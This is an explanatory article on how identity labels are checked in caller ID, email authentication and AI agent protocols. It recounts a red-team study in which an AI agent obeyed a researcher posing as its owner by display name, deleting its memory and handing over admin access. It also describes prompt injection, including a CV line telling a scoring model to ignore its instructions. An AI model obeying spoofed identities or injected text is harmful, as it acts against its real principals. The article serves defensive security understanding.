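# Self-asserted identity labels, from caller ID to AI agent protocols

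## What an identity label is and what it takes to check one

An identity label is the name, number, address or role that the receiver of a message uses to judge who is at the other end. Examples include the number on a ringing phone, the From line of an email, the profile name in a chat app and the company name on a website. In many systems the label is self-asserted, meaning that the party it describes writes it and nobody else checks it. People and programs often act on it anyway. Phone companies, email providers and browser makers have spent years adding checks to systems that began without them, and the designers of protocols that let AI programs find, instruct and pay one another now face the same problem.

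In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of AI agents on Discord, a chat service. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, often with access to accounts and tools. One agent, Ash, had an owner named Chris. A researcher who was not the owner changed the display name on their own account to "Chris", opened a new private channel and gave Ash orders. Ash obeyed, deleting the files that held its memory and giving away administrative access.

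### Label, identifier, binding, attester

The same researcher had already tried the name "Chris" in the channel where Ash had refused their earlier requests. That attempt failed because Ash checked the account's Discord user ID, a number that stays the same when the display name changes.

A display name is a free-text label that an account holder can change at will. A user ID is a stable identifier that a system assigns and that its holder cannot change to match someone else's. The *Glossary* accompanying the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an "identifier" as a data object that belongs to one entity in a given context and is never assigned to another entity there. By that definition, "Chris" was not an identifier. It was closer to what NIST calls a claimed identity, a "declaration of unvalidated and unverified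 personal attributes".

Engineers who build sign-in systems have long known about this problem. The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* is a standard that lets a person sign in to one website with an account at another. It allows a website to recognise a returning user only by the combination of the issuer, which is the service that holds the account, and a subject code that the issuer never gives to anyone else. It forbids using a name, email address or phone number for this, since an issuer may give an old email address to a new person. Many programmers do it anyway. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) sorted 470 security advisories about OpenClaw, the software on which Ash ran. Of these, 119 concerned the part that receives messages from chat platforms, and the recurring cause was that the software decided whom to trust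 by sender details that the sender could change.

A user ID is stable, so Ash could use it to tell that two messages came from the same account, but not whose account it was. The new channel lacked a binding, which is a checked link between an identity label and the party with the right to use it. The party that vouches for a binding is the attester, and its statement of what it has checked is an attestation. Discord vouches that a message came from a certain account, but nobody had vouched, in a form that Ash could look up, that a certain account was the owner's. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's user ID into the agent's standing instructions as a partial fix, which would supply the missing binding.

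An attester must also be independent of whatever is in doubt. In another test, a researcher emailed two agents, claimed to be their owner Andy, and warned that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts. Both agents rejected the story, which was false. But they checked it by messaging the Discord account to ask whether it was still Andy, and a thief in control of the account would have given the same answer.

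### Spoofing, lookalikes and correct labels that mislead

Spoofing means presenting a label that belongs to someone else. A fraudster who makes a bank's number appear on a customer's phone is spoofing, and so was the researcher who posed as Chris. A good binding defeats this because only the bank can show its right to the number.

A lookalike is a label that the sender has the right to use but that resembles someone else's. For example, someone can register a domain that differs from a bank's by one letter and send email from it. That email can pass every technical check because the sender controls the domain. A hurried reader has trouble telling the two domains apart, even though a computer can do so easily.

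A correct label can still mislead. A scammer can rent a local phone number, so that the number on the screen is really theirs but the area code suggests a neighbour. Someone can also lawfully register a company under a name that a famous firm uses elsewhere, and obtain a certificate in that name. In both cases, the receiver draws a conclusion that the label doesn't support (this caller lives nearby, this is the famous firm), and a stricter check would only confirm that the label is correct.

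Telling spoofing from a lookalike requires that someone has decided who owns the label. Phone numbers and domains have rightful holders because carriers and registries allot them. Where names have no owner, an impostor can copy one exactly instead of misspelling it, as when Discord let a second account take the owner's display name. The same gap exists in the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which agents use to find one another and hand over tasks. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that states its name, provider, skills and address. As *Agent Name Collision Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes, nothing guarantees that the name on a card is unique, and a proposal to the protocol's developers would add a persistent identifier.

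### Authentication, authorisation and honesty

Authentication establishes who someone is, and authorisation determines what they may do. No identity check measures whether they tell the truth.

NIST defines authentication as a claimant showing that they are an account's holder by proving possession and control of something tied to the account, such as a password or a key stored in a device. Establishing who the holder is takes a separate step, identity proofing, in which a service collects evidence such as a driving licence, checks that it is genuine and checks that it belongs to the applicant. The guidelines assign separate assurance levels to proofing and login. A fraudster who opened an account with false papers can therefore log in to it with excellent security for years. A service can also use a pseudonymous identifier, a unique but meaningless value, to recognise a returning visitor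 without learning anything else about them.

NIST defines authorisation as a decision to grant access, usually automated and based on the requester's attributes. Logging in under her own name doesn't give a bank clerk the right to read every customer's file. In Ash's case, once the agent had taken the account for Chris's, no order required separate authorisation, including the order to wipe its own memory.

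Agents make authorisation harder because they act for others. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, and delegation is the principal's grant of limited authority to the agent, which the agent may pass on in part. A receiver then has to identify both the agent and the principal, and check the grant. The existing guidelines do not cover this well, if only because they define a "subject" as a natural person. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft for public comment, treat identification, authentication and authorisation as separate problems for agents. Their open questions include how an agent can prove its authority to perform a specific action and how to handle delegation when it acts "on behalf of" somebody.

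Many people give the agent their own password. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, in NIST's *Back to the Future*, object that a service may then struggle to tell the agent from the human. They want each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it. They also warn about API keys, the secret strings that programs send with their requests. An API key does not prove identity, because any person or program that obtains it can use it.

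None of these checks establishes that the label's holder is honest. The CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate issuers and browser makers, writes the rules for certificates that carry a company's name. Its *EV Guidelines 2.0.4* lists identifying the legal entity that controls a website as a primary purpose of these certificates, and helping against phishing and fraud only as a secondary one. A shopper who knows the legal entity knows whom to sue, which is useful, but still doesn't know whether the goods exist.

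### What a digital signature and a certificate prove

Most of the stronger bindings in use rely on digital signatures. A digital signature is a code made with a secret key that anyone can check with the matching public key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) sets out the steps. The signer generates two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private one secret and gives out the public one. In most of the approved methods, the signer's software then runs the message through a hash function, which condenses a text of any length into a short digest. The function is designed so that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same digest. The software then computes the signature from the digest and the private key. The receiver's software computes a digest of the message that arrived and checks it against the signature using the public key. If even a comma has changed on the way,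 the digest is different and the check fails.

NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a shorter overview, lists two assurances: the claimed signer signed the information, and nobody modified it afterwards. The mathematics alone provides only the second. It shows that whoever made the signature held a certain private key, but not who that person was. In the standard's example, anyone can generate a working pair of keys, sign a message and claim that the President of the United States signed it. Exposing the false claim requires something that ties the key to a person.

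A certificate is a signed statement by an attester, called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a named party. The authority asks the applicant for proof of identity, puts the name and the public key into one file and signs the file with its own private key. It should also ask for proof that the applicant holds the matching private key. NIST warns that otherwise a dishonest applicant could attach their own name to another person's public key and claim to be the source of messages that the other person signed.

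A receiver with a signed message and a certificate checks the authority's signature on the certificate and uses the public key in the certificate to check the sender's signature on the message. The authority's own key may rest on a certificate from a higher authority, and the chain can continue through further authorities. It ends at a trust anchor, a key that the receiver's software trusts because somebody built it in or installed it by a secure route. This lets a receiver check senders it has never dealt with, but it must rely on a few authorities that it usually did not choose.

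A valid signature is evidence that the holder of a key signed exactly this text. A valid certificate adds evidence that an authority was satisfied about the name that goes with the key, and it is only as reliable as the authority's checks. A thief who copies the private key can produce signatures that pass every test, and the key's rightful owner can sign a false statement.

### Why a program that reads text can take a label for a fact

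Ordinary software compares identifiers and checks signatures by exact calculation, but a language model reads a name as text, in the same stream as the instructions that come with it. This allows prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it so that the model takes it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's program that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

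Databases once had a similar weakness, which developers fixed by passing commands and data separately, so that the database never runs data as a command. David C doubts that language models will ever have as complete a fix, because a model only predicts what comes next in a run of text, with no internal distinction between commands and data.

Developers try to mark who is speaking by enclosing each stretch of text in tags that give its role, such as user, model reasoning or tool output. These tags are identity labels too, and the attacker cannot write them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models rely on these tags. They enclosed identical passages of neutral web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from a model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could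 learn only the tags' effect on that activity.

They then applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening. It rated the model's reasoning passages as reasoning with an average probability of 85%, or 83% when the tags were removed. When the researchers enclosed the whole conversation in tags for user text, the reasoning passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. The model's internal activity followed the style of the text, and the tags made almost no difference. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion to 70% where it found the most. Style seems to contribute to the success of these attacks. When the researchers reworded injected passages that imitated a model's reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

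A check whose result reaches the model only as words is weak, because a stranger can type "verified owner" as easily as a platform can. David C recommends using ordinary, predictable software around the model to limit what it can do. He also passes on the rule that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has.

### Five questions for every case

Phone networks, email, websites and agent protocols differ in most technical respects. Five questions make them comparable.

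1. Who writes the label? On Discord the account holder does. Elsewhere it may be a carrier, a registry or a company that sends messages for others.
2. What stable identifier lies beneath it? There may be none, or there may be one that the receiver never looks at.
3. Who vouches for the binding, and what do they lose by vouching wrongly? An attester that risks its licence or its place in every browser has a reason to check carefully. One that collects a fee for each approval and bears no cost for mistakes has a reason to hurry.
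4. What does the receiver see? A careful check is of little use if its result never reaches the person or program that has to decide, or reaches them in a form that an impostor can copy.
5. What does the check leave out? Lookalikes, stolen accounts and correct but misleading labels can all get past a sound binding, and so can a properly identified party that asks for something it has no right to or tells lies.

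## Caller ID: numbers and names supplied by the caller

Caller ID shows the receiver of a call a number and often a name. The number comes from the caller's side of the connection. The network uses the dialled number to route the call and doesn't need the caller's own, so the call goes through whatever number the caller's side supplies, much as a letter arrives whatever return address the sender wrote.

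On a home line, the local carrier fills in the calling number itself, since it knows which line is calling. A company, however, may have 500 extensions sharing 30 outgoing lines, and only its switchboard can identify which extension placed a call, so the carrier accepts the number that the switchboard sends. Internet telephony let anyone with the right software supply a number in the same way. An internet call opens with an INVITE, a message in the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), and the caller's equipment writes the calling number into it. The call may then cross several carriers, and those in the middle pass the number on because they have no record of who holds it.

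In the US, the name usually doesn't travel with the call. The receiver's carrier looks up the number in a caller-name (CNAM) database, which returns up to 15 characters. The carrier that serves the number supplies the entry, often using whatever name the customer gave. A fraudster who sends a hospital's number therefore gets the hospital's name displayed as well. Mobile phones similarly look up the number in their address books, so a call that shows a mother's number comes up as "Mum". Because the name depends entirely on the number, it isn't a second piece of evidence about who is calling.

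Some callers have good reason to show a number other than the one they are calling from, and the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), allows it. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a notice inviting comment on stricter rules, gives the example of a business that shows its main number in place of the number of a line it uses only for outgoing calls. A doctor phoning a patient from home may want the clinic's number to appear. US law forbids misleading caller ID only when the caller means to defraud, cause harm or wrongly obtain something of value. A carrier that blocked every call whose number didn't match its line would block the doctor too, so it has the harder task of finding out whether the caller has a right to use the number.

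### How a carrier signs a call

The US system for checking this is STIR/SHAKEN. STIR is a set of protocols by internet engineers, and SHAKEN is the phone industry's specification for using them. Congress called for its speedy introduction in 2019 in a law against illegal robocalls, which are automated calls that usually play a recorded or artificial voice. Carriers have now been deploying it for roughly five years, according to the FCC commissioner Trusty (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*. A signed call goes through these steps:

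1. The carrier first obtains a certificate. An industry body called the Governance Authority sets the conditions, and a company called iconectiv applies them and gives each qualifying carrier a code. The carrier presents the code to one of 11 approved certification authorities, which issues the certificate. Certificates expire, so the carrier has to present its code again from time to time.
2. A customer places a call. The originating carrier, which puts the call onto the public network, decides how much it knows about the customer and the number, and chooses an attestation level of A, B or C.
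3. The carrier's software writes a short token, called a PASSporT, that holds the calling number, the called number, the time and the level. It signs the token with the carrier's private key.
4. The token travels inside the INVITE, together with the address where other carriers can fetch the certificate. Carriers in the middle should pass it along.
5. The receiving carrier fetches the certificate and checks both it and the signature. It also compares the numbers in the token with those in the call. Because the token includes the called number and the time, a fraudster can't usefully copy it from one call and attach it to a later call to somebody else.

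The originating carrier signs the PASSporT but does not encrypt it, so any carrier along the route can read it without a key. The FCC's notice incorrectly describes the originating carrier as "encrypting" the call information and the receiving carrier as decrypting it.

Receiving carriers mostly use the result as one input to the software that decides whether to block a call or label it as spam. Some phones also show a tick or a word such as "verified".

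STIR/SHAKEN provides stronger evidence of the carrier's identity than of the caller's link to the number. An approved authority vouches that the signing key belongs to the carrier. The receiver cares about the caller's link to the number, but only the carrier attests to that, and the caller is the carrier's paying customer.

### What A, B and C mean

A standard by ATIS, a telecoms industry body, defines three levels of attestation. A carrier that gives an A, or full attestation, asserts that it put the call onto the internet-based phone network, has a direct, authenticated relationship with the customer and can identify them, and has verified the customer's association with the number. A carrier that gives a B, or partial attestation, asserts all of this except the customer's association with the number. A C, or gateway attestation, is for a carrier with no relationship to the caller, such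 as one that takes in calls from abroad. The standard also permits a C when a carrier can't meet the conditions for an A or a B.

Suppose a dental practice gets both its line and its number from one carrier. When the receptionist phones a patient, the carrier places the call on the network, knows the practice as a customer, and has a record of assigning it the number. It therefore signs the call with an A attestation. The patient's carrier checks the signature, finds that the numbers match, and has good grounds to believe that nobody has spoofed the practice's number.

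Now suppose the practice hires a firm to phone patients with reminders. The firm buys its outgoing calls from a second carrier and shows the practice's number so patients can ring back. The practice has agreed to this, so the call is lawful. But the second carrier didn't assign the number and has no record linking it to the reminder firm. It knows who its customer is, so it can sign the call with a B at most. If the firm had called through a foreign carrier, the US carrier that received the call would have given it a C.

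Honest callers can therefore get low grades. Convo, a company that provides video relay calls for Deaf people, told the FCC that its users' calls might receive a C and that carriers might then block them or mark them as spam. A swindler, meanwhile, can meet every condition for an A by opening an account with a carrier and renting a number from it.

### The knowledge gap

The FCC uses the term "knowledge gap" for cases where the carrier that signs a call can't tell whether the caller may use the number. This happens when a company gets its numbers from one carrier and places its calls through another, as the reminder firm did. It also happens when the caller buys service from a reseller, a company that buys phone service in bulk and sells it on. The originating carrier knows the reseller but not the reseller's customers, and the service may be resold several times before it reaches the caller.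 Both gaps can affect the same call.

Carriers and internet phone companies can get phone numbers directly from the administrator of the North American numbering plan, but many users get theirs through several levels of resellers. In a March proposal on numbering rules, the FCC (2026) said that this wide and indirect distribution helps enable robocalls, and that some of the most extensive illegal schemes involve resellers.

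Callers can also exploit a loophole specific to mobile numbers by using a SIM box, a device that holds many ordinary SIM cards and feeds calls from the internet into a mobile network as though subscribers were dialling them. The mobile carrier issued the numbers on those SIM cards, so it can give the calls an A in good faith. TNS, a company that sells robocall detection to carriers, lists SIM boxes among the reasons an A now gives less assurance than it did.

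### Signatures that get lost on the way

STIR/SHAKEN works only where networks use internet protocols from end to end. Older circuits, which the industry calls TDM, can't carry its signed token, so a call that crosses one arrives without it.

The loss falls mostly on smaller carriers. TNS (2025) found that 85% of traffic between the largest US carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller carriers. The share for the largest carriers, which TNS says include Verizon, AT&T, T-Mobile, UScellular, Lumen, Comcast and Charter, was 86% in 2024. That year, the percentage of signed calls between smaller carriers fell by nearly a quarter, according to an earlier TNS report, which says that robocallers exploited these carriers' reliance on TDM circuits.

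TransNexus, which sells signing and call-blocking software, instead measures the calls that hundreds of its client companies receive from other carriers. In February 2026, 44.5% of these calls arrived with a signature (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026*, 2026). By August the share had reached 54.8%, the highest the company has recorded (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, 2026).

Some of the loss may be deliberate. A signature identifies the carrier that vouched for a call, so a carrier that vouches for robocallers has a reason to want it lost. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025), TransNexus suspects that some signers deliberately route calls over older circuits to "launder their identity" from the calls. The FCC takes the possibility seriously enough to propose a ban.

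### Robocalls with an A

YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, counted just under 3.8 billion robocalls to US consumers in October 2025, a total that includes lawful calls such as appointment reminders. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025) puts the first ten months of that year at 44.5 billion. The attestation levels do help to sort such calls from others. These are TransNexus' figures for August 2026:

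| Attestation level | Share of all calls received | Robocalls among calls at this level |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% |

A call with a C was almost five times as likely to be a robocall as one with an A. But calls with an A are so much more common that software letting them all through would, by these figures, let through roughly two in five signed robocalls. (This is only an estimate, because the shares for the three levels add up to less than 54.8%.)

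An A is even less informative to the receiver when the call comes from one of the worst offenders. TransNexus tracks the ten carriers with the highest percentage of robocalls among the calls they sign. In June 2026 these carriers gave an A to 97.4% of their signed calls, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from June 2026* (2026). By August the figure had dropped to 71%, and another 27% received a C. Two months of data from ten carriers aren't enough to show whether this is a trend.

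An A on a robocall can mean that the carrier vouched wrongly, or that it vouched correctly for a robocaller with a rented number. TransNexus' counts don't separate the two, but other evidence in the FCC's notice does. TNS looked at calls that displayed invalid numbers. No customer could have a right to such a number, so any A on these calls must be wrong. In the first half of 2025, certain large carriers gave an A to around 8% of their calls with invalid numbers, and smaller carriers to 57% of theirs.

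The American Bankers Association, a trade group, examined 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or B attestation. A carrier that gives a B does not vouch for the caller's right to the number, so a B on a spoofed call may be accurate. The figure is therefore weaker evidence of bad attestation than it seems, but it does show how little the system protected those 47 companies.

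The FCC gives two explanations for wrong attestations within two paragraphs of its notice. It first says the primary cause is a lack of specific rules about what counts as verification. The ATIS standard does leave each carrier to decide, under its own policy, what gives a customer a legitimate right to a number, with the carrier's reputation as the safeguard. The FCC then says the main driver is the presence of bad carriers. Clearer rules would help confused carriers but would not stop dishonest ones, which the Governance Authority would have to expel by revoking their codes.

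ZipDX, a phone service company, gave the FCC evidence that a carrier may assign a higher attestation level than a call warrants to make it look trustworthy, or a lower one to attract less scrutiny. The FCC also worries that some carriers may sell higher levels along with other products, and it asked for evidence of whether they do.

### Lingo Telecom and the cloned voice

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received calls in which an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in it. The calls displayed the number of a local political operative who knew nothing about them. According to an FCC release, political consultant Steve Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting, which used Life Corp. to send the calls through Lingo Telecom. Lingo, the originating carrier, signed the calls with an A-level attestation.

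Lingo hadn't assigned the number. TransNexus' *Originating provider fined for improper attestation* recounts that Lingo first told the FCC it had applied the A attestation inadvertently. Lingo also said that it gave an A to numbers from other carriers if the customer certified that it had a verified association with the number. TransNexus' *Lingo FCC compliance plan and lessons for other providers* reports that Lingo regarded its contract with Life Corp. as the verification. The FCC rejected this. Lingo had signed its customer's self-asserted claim as if it had checked it.

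Under the ATIS definitions, Lingo could have given the calls a B at most, because it had put them on the network and knew Life Corp. but had no evidence about the number. It was also two companies away from Kramer. Carriers deliver calls with a B every day, so a B wouldn't have stopped these, but it also wouldn't have falsely indicated to the receiving carriers that Lingo had evidence about the number.

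The FCC proposed fining Lingo $2 million, calculated as $1,000 for each of 2,000 calls. According to its 2026 notice, 3,978 spoofed calls carried an A attestation. In August 2024 Lingo settled for $1 million and a compliance plan. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), Lingo must use independent records to verify the identity and line of business of each customer and upstream carrier, and may give an A only where Lingo itself supplied the number. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all state charges in June 2025, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

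STIR/SHAKEN has no bearing on whose voice is on the line. If Kramer had rented a number from Lingo and used the same recording, an A would have been correct. (The rules on artificial voices, and on AI agents that place calls, are a separate matter.)

### Proposals for verified names

In October 2025 the FCC proposed rules on call branding, the display of a caller's verified name and sometimes a logo on the receiver's screen. Receiving carriers that show customers when a call has an A-level attestation would also have to show the caller's verified name. The FCC also asked whether originating carriers should have to verify a customer's identity before giving that attestation. A tick beside an unfamiliar number means that the number is genuine, but people can easily take it to mean that the caller is genuine too.

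Rich Call Data is one way to deliver caller names. The originating side puts the name into signed call data, so the receiver's carrier no longer depends on a database lookup. CTIA, the wireless carriers' association, runs a branding scheme that shows how callers might be checked. A company that registers must list all the numbers it wants to use, which are compared with outside databases, and warrant that it has the right to use them.

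Many in the industry objected to relying on A-level attestations before fixing them. TNS told the FCC that it should resolve the problem of wrong attestations before using any level to decide whether to show a name. Verizon wanted the FCC to go after the carriers that abuse the system. Unified Office, a smaller phone company, argued for keeping the existing levels and strengthening oversight of them. Consumer advocates and carriers, including the National Consumer Law Center and T-Mobile, told the FCC that improper attestations are widespread.

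The objection is strong because a name persuades people more than a number does. Under the present system, a wrong A attestation may put a misleading tick on a call. If carriers verify names as loosely as Lingo verified numbers, a fraudster's call would show a bank's name backed by a digital signature.

### Proposals for identity checks on customers

Existing rules require originating carriers to take "affirmative, effective" measures to know their customers, but don't specify those measures. On 30 April 2026 the FCC proposed requiring carriers to collect and verify a customer's name, physical address and government identity number, among other details, before starting service. The FCC also proposed penalties for each call made in breach of the rules, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice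 Providers* (2026). Carriers would have to keep the records for four years after the customer leaves and check again when warning signs appear, according to DLA Piper's *FCC seeks more prescriptive “know your customer” obligations for originating providers* (2026).

Per-call penalties would give careless attesters more to lose, an incentive STIR/SHAKEN has lacked. Most of the opposition concerns privacy. Liu and Quintin (2026), in *The FCC's Spam Call Proposal Is Just a Data Collection Scheme*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argue that the plan would collect vast amounts of personal information from everyone who wants a phone number and would fail to stop the unwanted calls. Cox (2026), in *FCC Wants to Kill Burner Phones*, points out that the burden would fall on people with good reasons for an anonymous phone, including survivors of domestic abuse.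 Sixteen groups had joined the privacy objections by August, according to *16 Groups Warn FCC's New 'Robocall Plan' Is Really About Dramatically Undermining Privacy* (2026) in Techdirt, a technology news site. Techdirt blames robocalls on the government's refusal to collect fines or hold large companies accountable.

The Lingo case gives the critics some support. Lingo knew who Life Corp. was, but a copy of Life Corp.'s papers would have revealed nothing about Kramer, and the FCC (2026) confines the proposed checks to originating carriers. Requiring papers only from customers who place calls in bulk would be less intrusive, but the FCC's case for checking everyone is strongest for SIM boxes, which this narrower rule would miss because they run on the kind of SIM card that anyone can buy in a shop.

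### Proposals for a stricter A

Under the May 2026 notice, the FCC would write the definitions of attestation levels A, B and C into its own rules, so that it could punish a breach without arguing over the meaning of an industry standard. It would also list the ways a carrier may establish that a customer has a right to a number.

The simplest way for a carrier to know that a customer may use a number is to have assigned it. The other is a delegate certificate, which the carrier that assigned the number provides to show that the holder may use it. The holder presents the certificate to whichever carrier places its calls, and that carrier can check the signature instead of taking the customer's word, even though it didn't assign the number. The FCC proposes to accept delegate certificates from phone companies that hand their customers' calls to another carrier, and asks whether ordinary businesses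 should be able to use them too. If so, the dental practice's reminder calls could receive an A-level attestation.

Carriers would no longer be able to rely, as Lingo did, on a customer's general promise to use only its own numbers. They also couldn't give an A to a call from a number that should never place calls, such as an unallocated one.

To deal with resellers, the FCC would require every company that serves callers directly to decide the attestation level for their calls, so that the judgement is made by someone who has met the customer, or at least billed them. Each carrier would also have to vet the carriers that send it traffic and refuse service to any that may be a source of illegal calls. The FCC's *Enhancing STIR-SHAKEN to Combat Illegal Robocalls* (2026), a summary of the draft, describes further measures against lost signatures. Carriers could no longer route calls so as to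 strip the token, and would have to block calls that arrive unsigned and sign any unsigned call that they carry for others.

In 2024 the FCC declined to make carriers accept delegate certificates, saying that it had too little evidence to weigh the benefits against the burdens. The notice reopens the question. In a related dispute about older networks, ATIS warned the FCC that "standards are not a proxy for regulations". The FCC thinks that the attestation levels have enough support and investment behind them to be an exception. Convo's worry about Deaf callers also becomes more pressing as more of the system depends on the grade. A relay service that gets a C through no fault of its own loses little while the grade is one input among several, but it would lose much more if carriers began to block calls because of a low grade.

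### Rules already adopted

Under rules in effect since 18 September 2025, a carrier that hires another company to sign its calls must choose the attestation level itself and have the calls signed with its own certificate (Mintz, 2025). An incorrect A-level attestation can therefore be traced to the carrier that chose it.

The FCC has also tightened access to phone numbers. In December 2025 it adopted rules requiring internet phone companies with direct access to numbers to meet certification and disclosure requirements on robocalls, public safety and national security (FCC, 2025). The requirements cover both existing and new holders of direct access, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. In November 2026 the FCC voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access, according to Mack (2026), in *FCC bans Chinese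 firms from direct access to US phone numbers*.

These measures apply to companies that get numbers directly from the administrator. A robocaller who rents numbers from a reseller never deals with the administrator, so the March 2026 proposal would extend some of the same certification duties to resellers.

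## Email: the From line and the display name

On a US phone call, the name on the screen usually comes from a database entry for the number. In an email, the sender writes both the name and the address, and nothing ties one to the other. Engineers have spent about twenty years adding checks on the part of the address after the @ sign, but the name is still whatever the sender typed.

### Five fields in one email

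Suppose that Maria Lopez, the finance director of Harbour Foods, asks her assistant Tom to email a clerk about an invoice. The company owns the domain harbour.example. Five fields in Tom's message bear on who sent it:

| Field | In Tom's message | Who fills it in | What the clerk sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope sender | bounces@harbour.example | The sending mail server | Usually nothing |
| Display name | Maria Lopez | The sender | The most prominent text, and in many phone apps the only text |
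| From address | maria@harbour.example | The sender, within limits set by the mail provider | Next to the name, or after a tap |
| Sender | tom@harbour.example | The sender's mail program or server | In some programs, a note that Tom sent this on Maria's behalf |
| Reply-To | invoices@harbour.example | The sender | Usually nothing until the clerk presses Reply |

Mail servers exchange the envelope sender before the message itself and use it to return messages that they can't deliver. The other four fields are inside the message. *Composition Kills* (Chen, Paxson and Jiang, 2020) notes that the original design of email doesn't require the fields to agree. A mail provider normally stops its customers from entering someone else's From address, but an attacker who runs a mail server can write anything in all five fields.

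### A forged address

An attacker who owns the domain ledgerpost.example wants the clerk to pay a false invoice. The attacker writes a message whose From line reads "Maria Lopez" and maria@harbour.example, and sends it from their own server. The clerk's mail provider runs three checks:

1. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks the server. A domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail in the domain name system (DNS), the public directory where computers look up domains. The receiving server takes the domain in the envelope sender, fetches that domain's list and looks for the server that is delivering the message.
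2. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks a digital signature. The sending server signs chosen fields and the body of the message, and states in the signature which domain is signing. The receiving server fetches that domain's public key from DNS and verifies the signature.
3. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) compares the results with the From address. The message passes if the domain in the From address matches a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. In the usual "relaxed" mode, news.harbour.example matches harbour.example because they belong to the same organisation.

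The attacker's server is on the list for ledgerpost.example, so SPF passes, and the attacker signs with that domain's key, so DKIM passes too. Both results are correct, but they concern a domain that the clerk never sees. DMARC then compares ledgerpost.example with harbour.example, finds no match, and fails the message. Writing harbour.example in the envelope or the signature wouldn't help the attacker, because Harbour Foods hasn't listed the attacker's server and the attacker doesn't have Harbour Foods' private key.

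Harbour Foods can also publish a policy on how it would like receivers to handle mail that fails. The options are "none" (no preference), "quarantine" (treat it as suspicious) and "reject".

### A false name that passes

The attacker can give up on the forged address and keep the name. The From line now reads "Maria Lopez" and m.lopez@ledgerpost.example.

| | Forged address | False display name |
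|---|---|---|
| Display name | Maria Lopez | Maria Lopez |
| Domain in the From address | harbour.example | ledgerpost.example |
| SPF | Pass for ledgerpost.example | Pass for ledgerpost.example |
| DKIM | Pass for ledgerpost.example | Pass for ledgerpost.example |
| DMARC | Fail | Pass |

The attacker authenticates their own domain, so every check passes, and a phone app that shows only the name displays the same sender as it would for the real Maria. Even without a domain, anyone can open a free mail account under the name Maria Lopez, and the provider will sign its messages.

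DMARC checks only whether the owner of the domain in the From address authorised its use. The current version of the standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, eds., 2026), explicitly excludes display names and lookalike domains. It also doesn't cover the part of the address before the @, so only Harbour Foods' own mail server can stop Tom from writing as maria@harbour.example. DMARC doesn't evaluate the Sender or Reply-To fields either, and a pass is not a judgement about the message or the domain's owner.

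### Business email compromise

The false invoice is a typical case of business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses as a boss, colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), victims filed 24,768 complaints of this kind in 2025 and lost $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Only investment fraud cost more. Bank transfers made up 86% of the reported payments.

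The FBI doesn't split this total by method, so we can't tell from it how much display names contributed. Some criminals break into the real mailbox of a director or supplier and write from there, so the name, address and domain are all genuine. The FBI also mentions cloned voices, and attributes about $30 million of the losses to cases that involved AI. CyberScoop, a security news site, points out that the figures cover only what victims reported to the FBI, so the real cost is probably higher.

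### Forged mail that arrives anyway

A message can fail a check and still reach the inbox. In *End-to-End Measurements of Email Spoofing Attacks*, Hu and Wang (2018) tested 35 popular mail services in December 2017 and January 2018. They sent each service 1,500 messages with forged addresses from 30 real domains. Ten domains had no SPF, DKIM or DMARC records, ten had records with a lenient policy, and ten had records with a "reject" policy. The researchers also varied the content, from a blank message to a real phishing text, and the type of internet address they sent from.

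Thirty-four of the 35 services delivered at least one forged message to the inbox. Hotmail blocked them all, but it delivered a message with a warning when the researchers forged the address of someone in the recipient's contacts. Across all services, 60.5% of messages forging a domain without records reached the inbox, compared with 47.3% for domains with lenient records and 28.4% for domains with strict ones. Gmail delivered 93% of the messages forging domains without records and none of those forging domains with strict records. Ten of the 16 services that checked DMARC blocked every message forging a domain with strict records.

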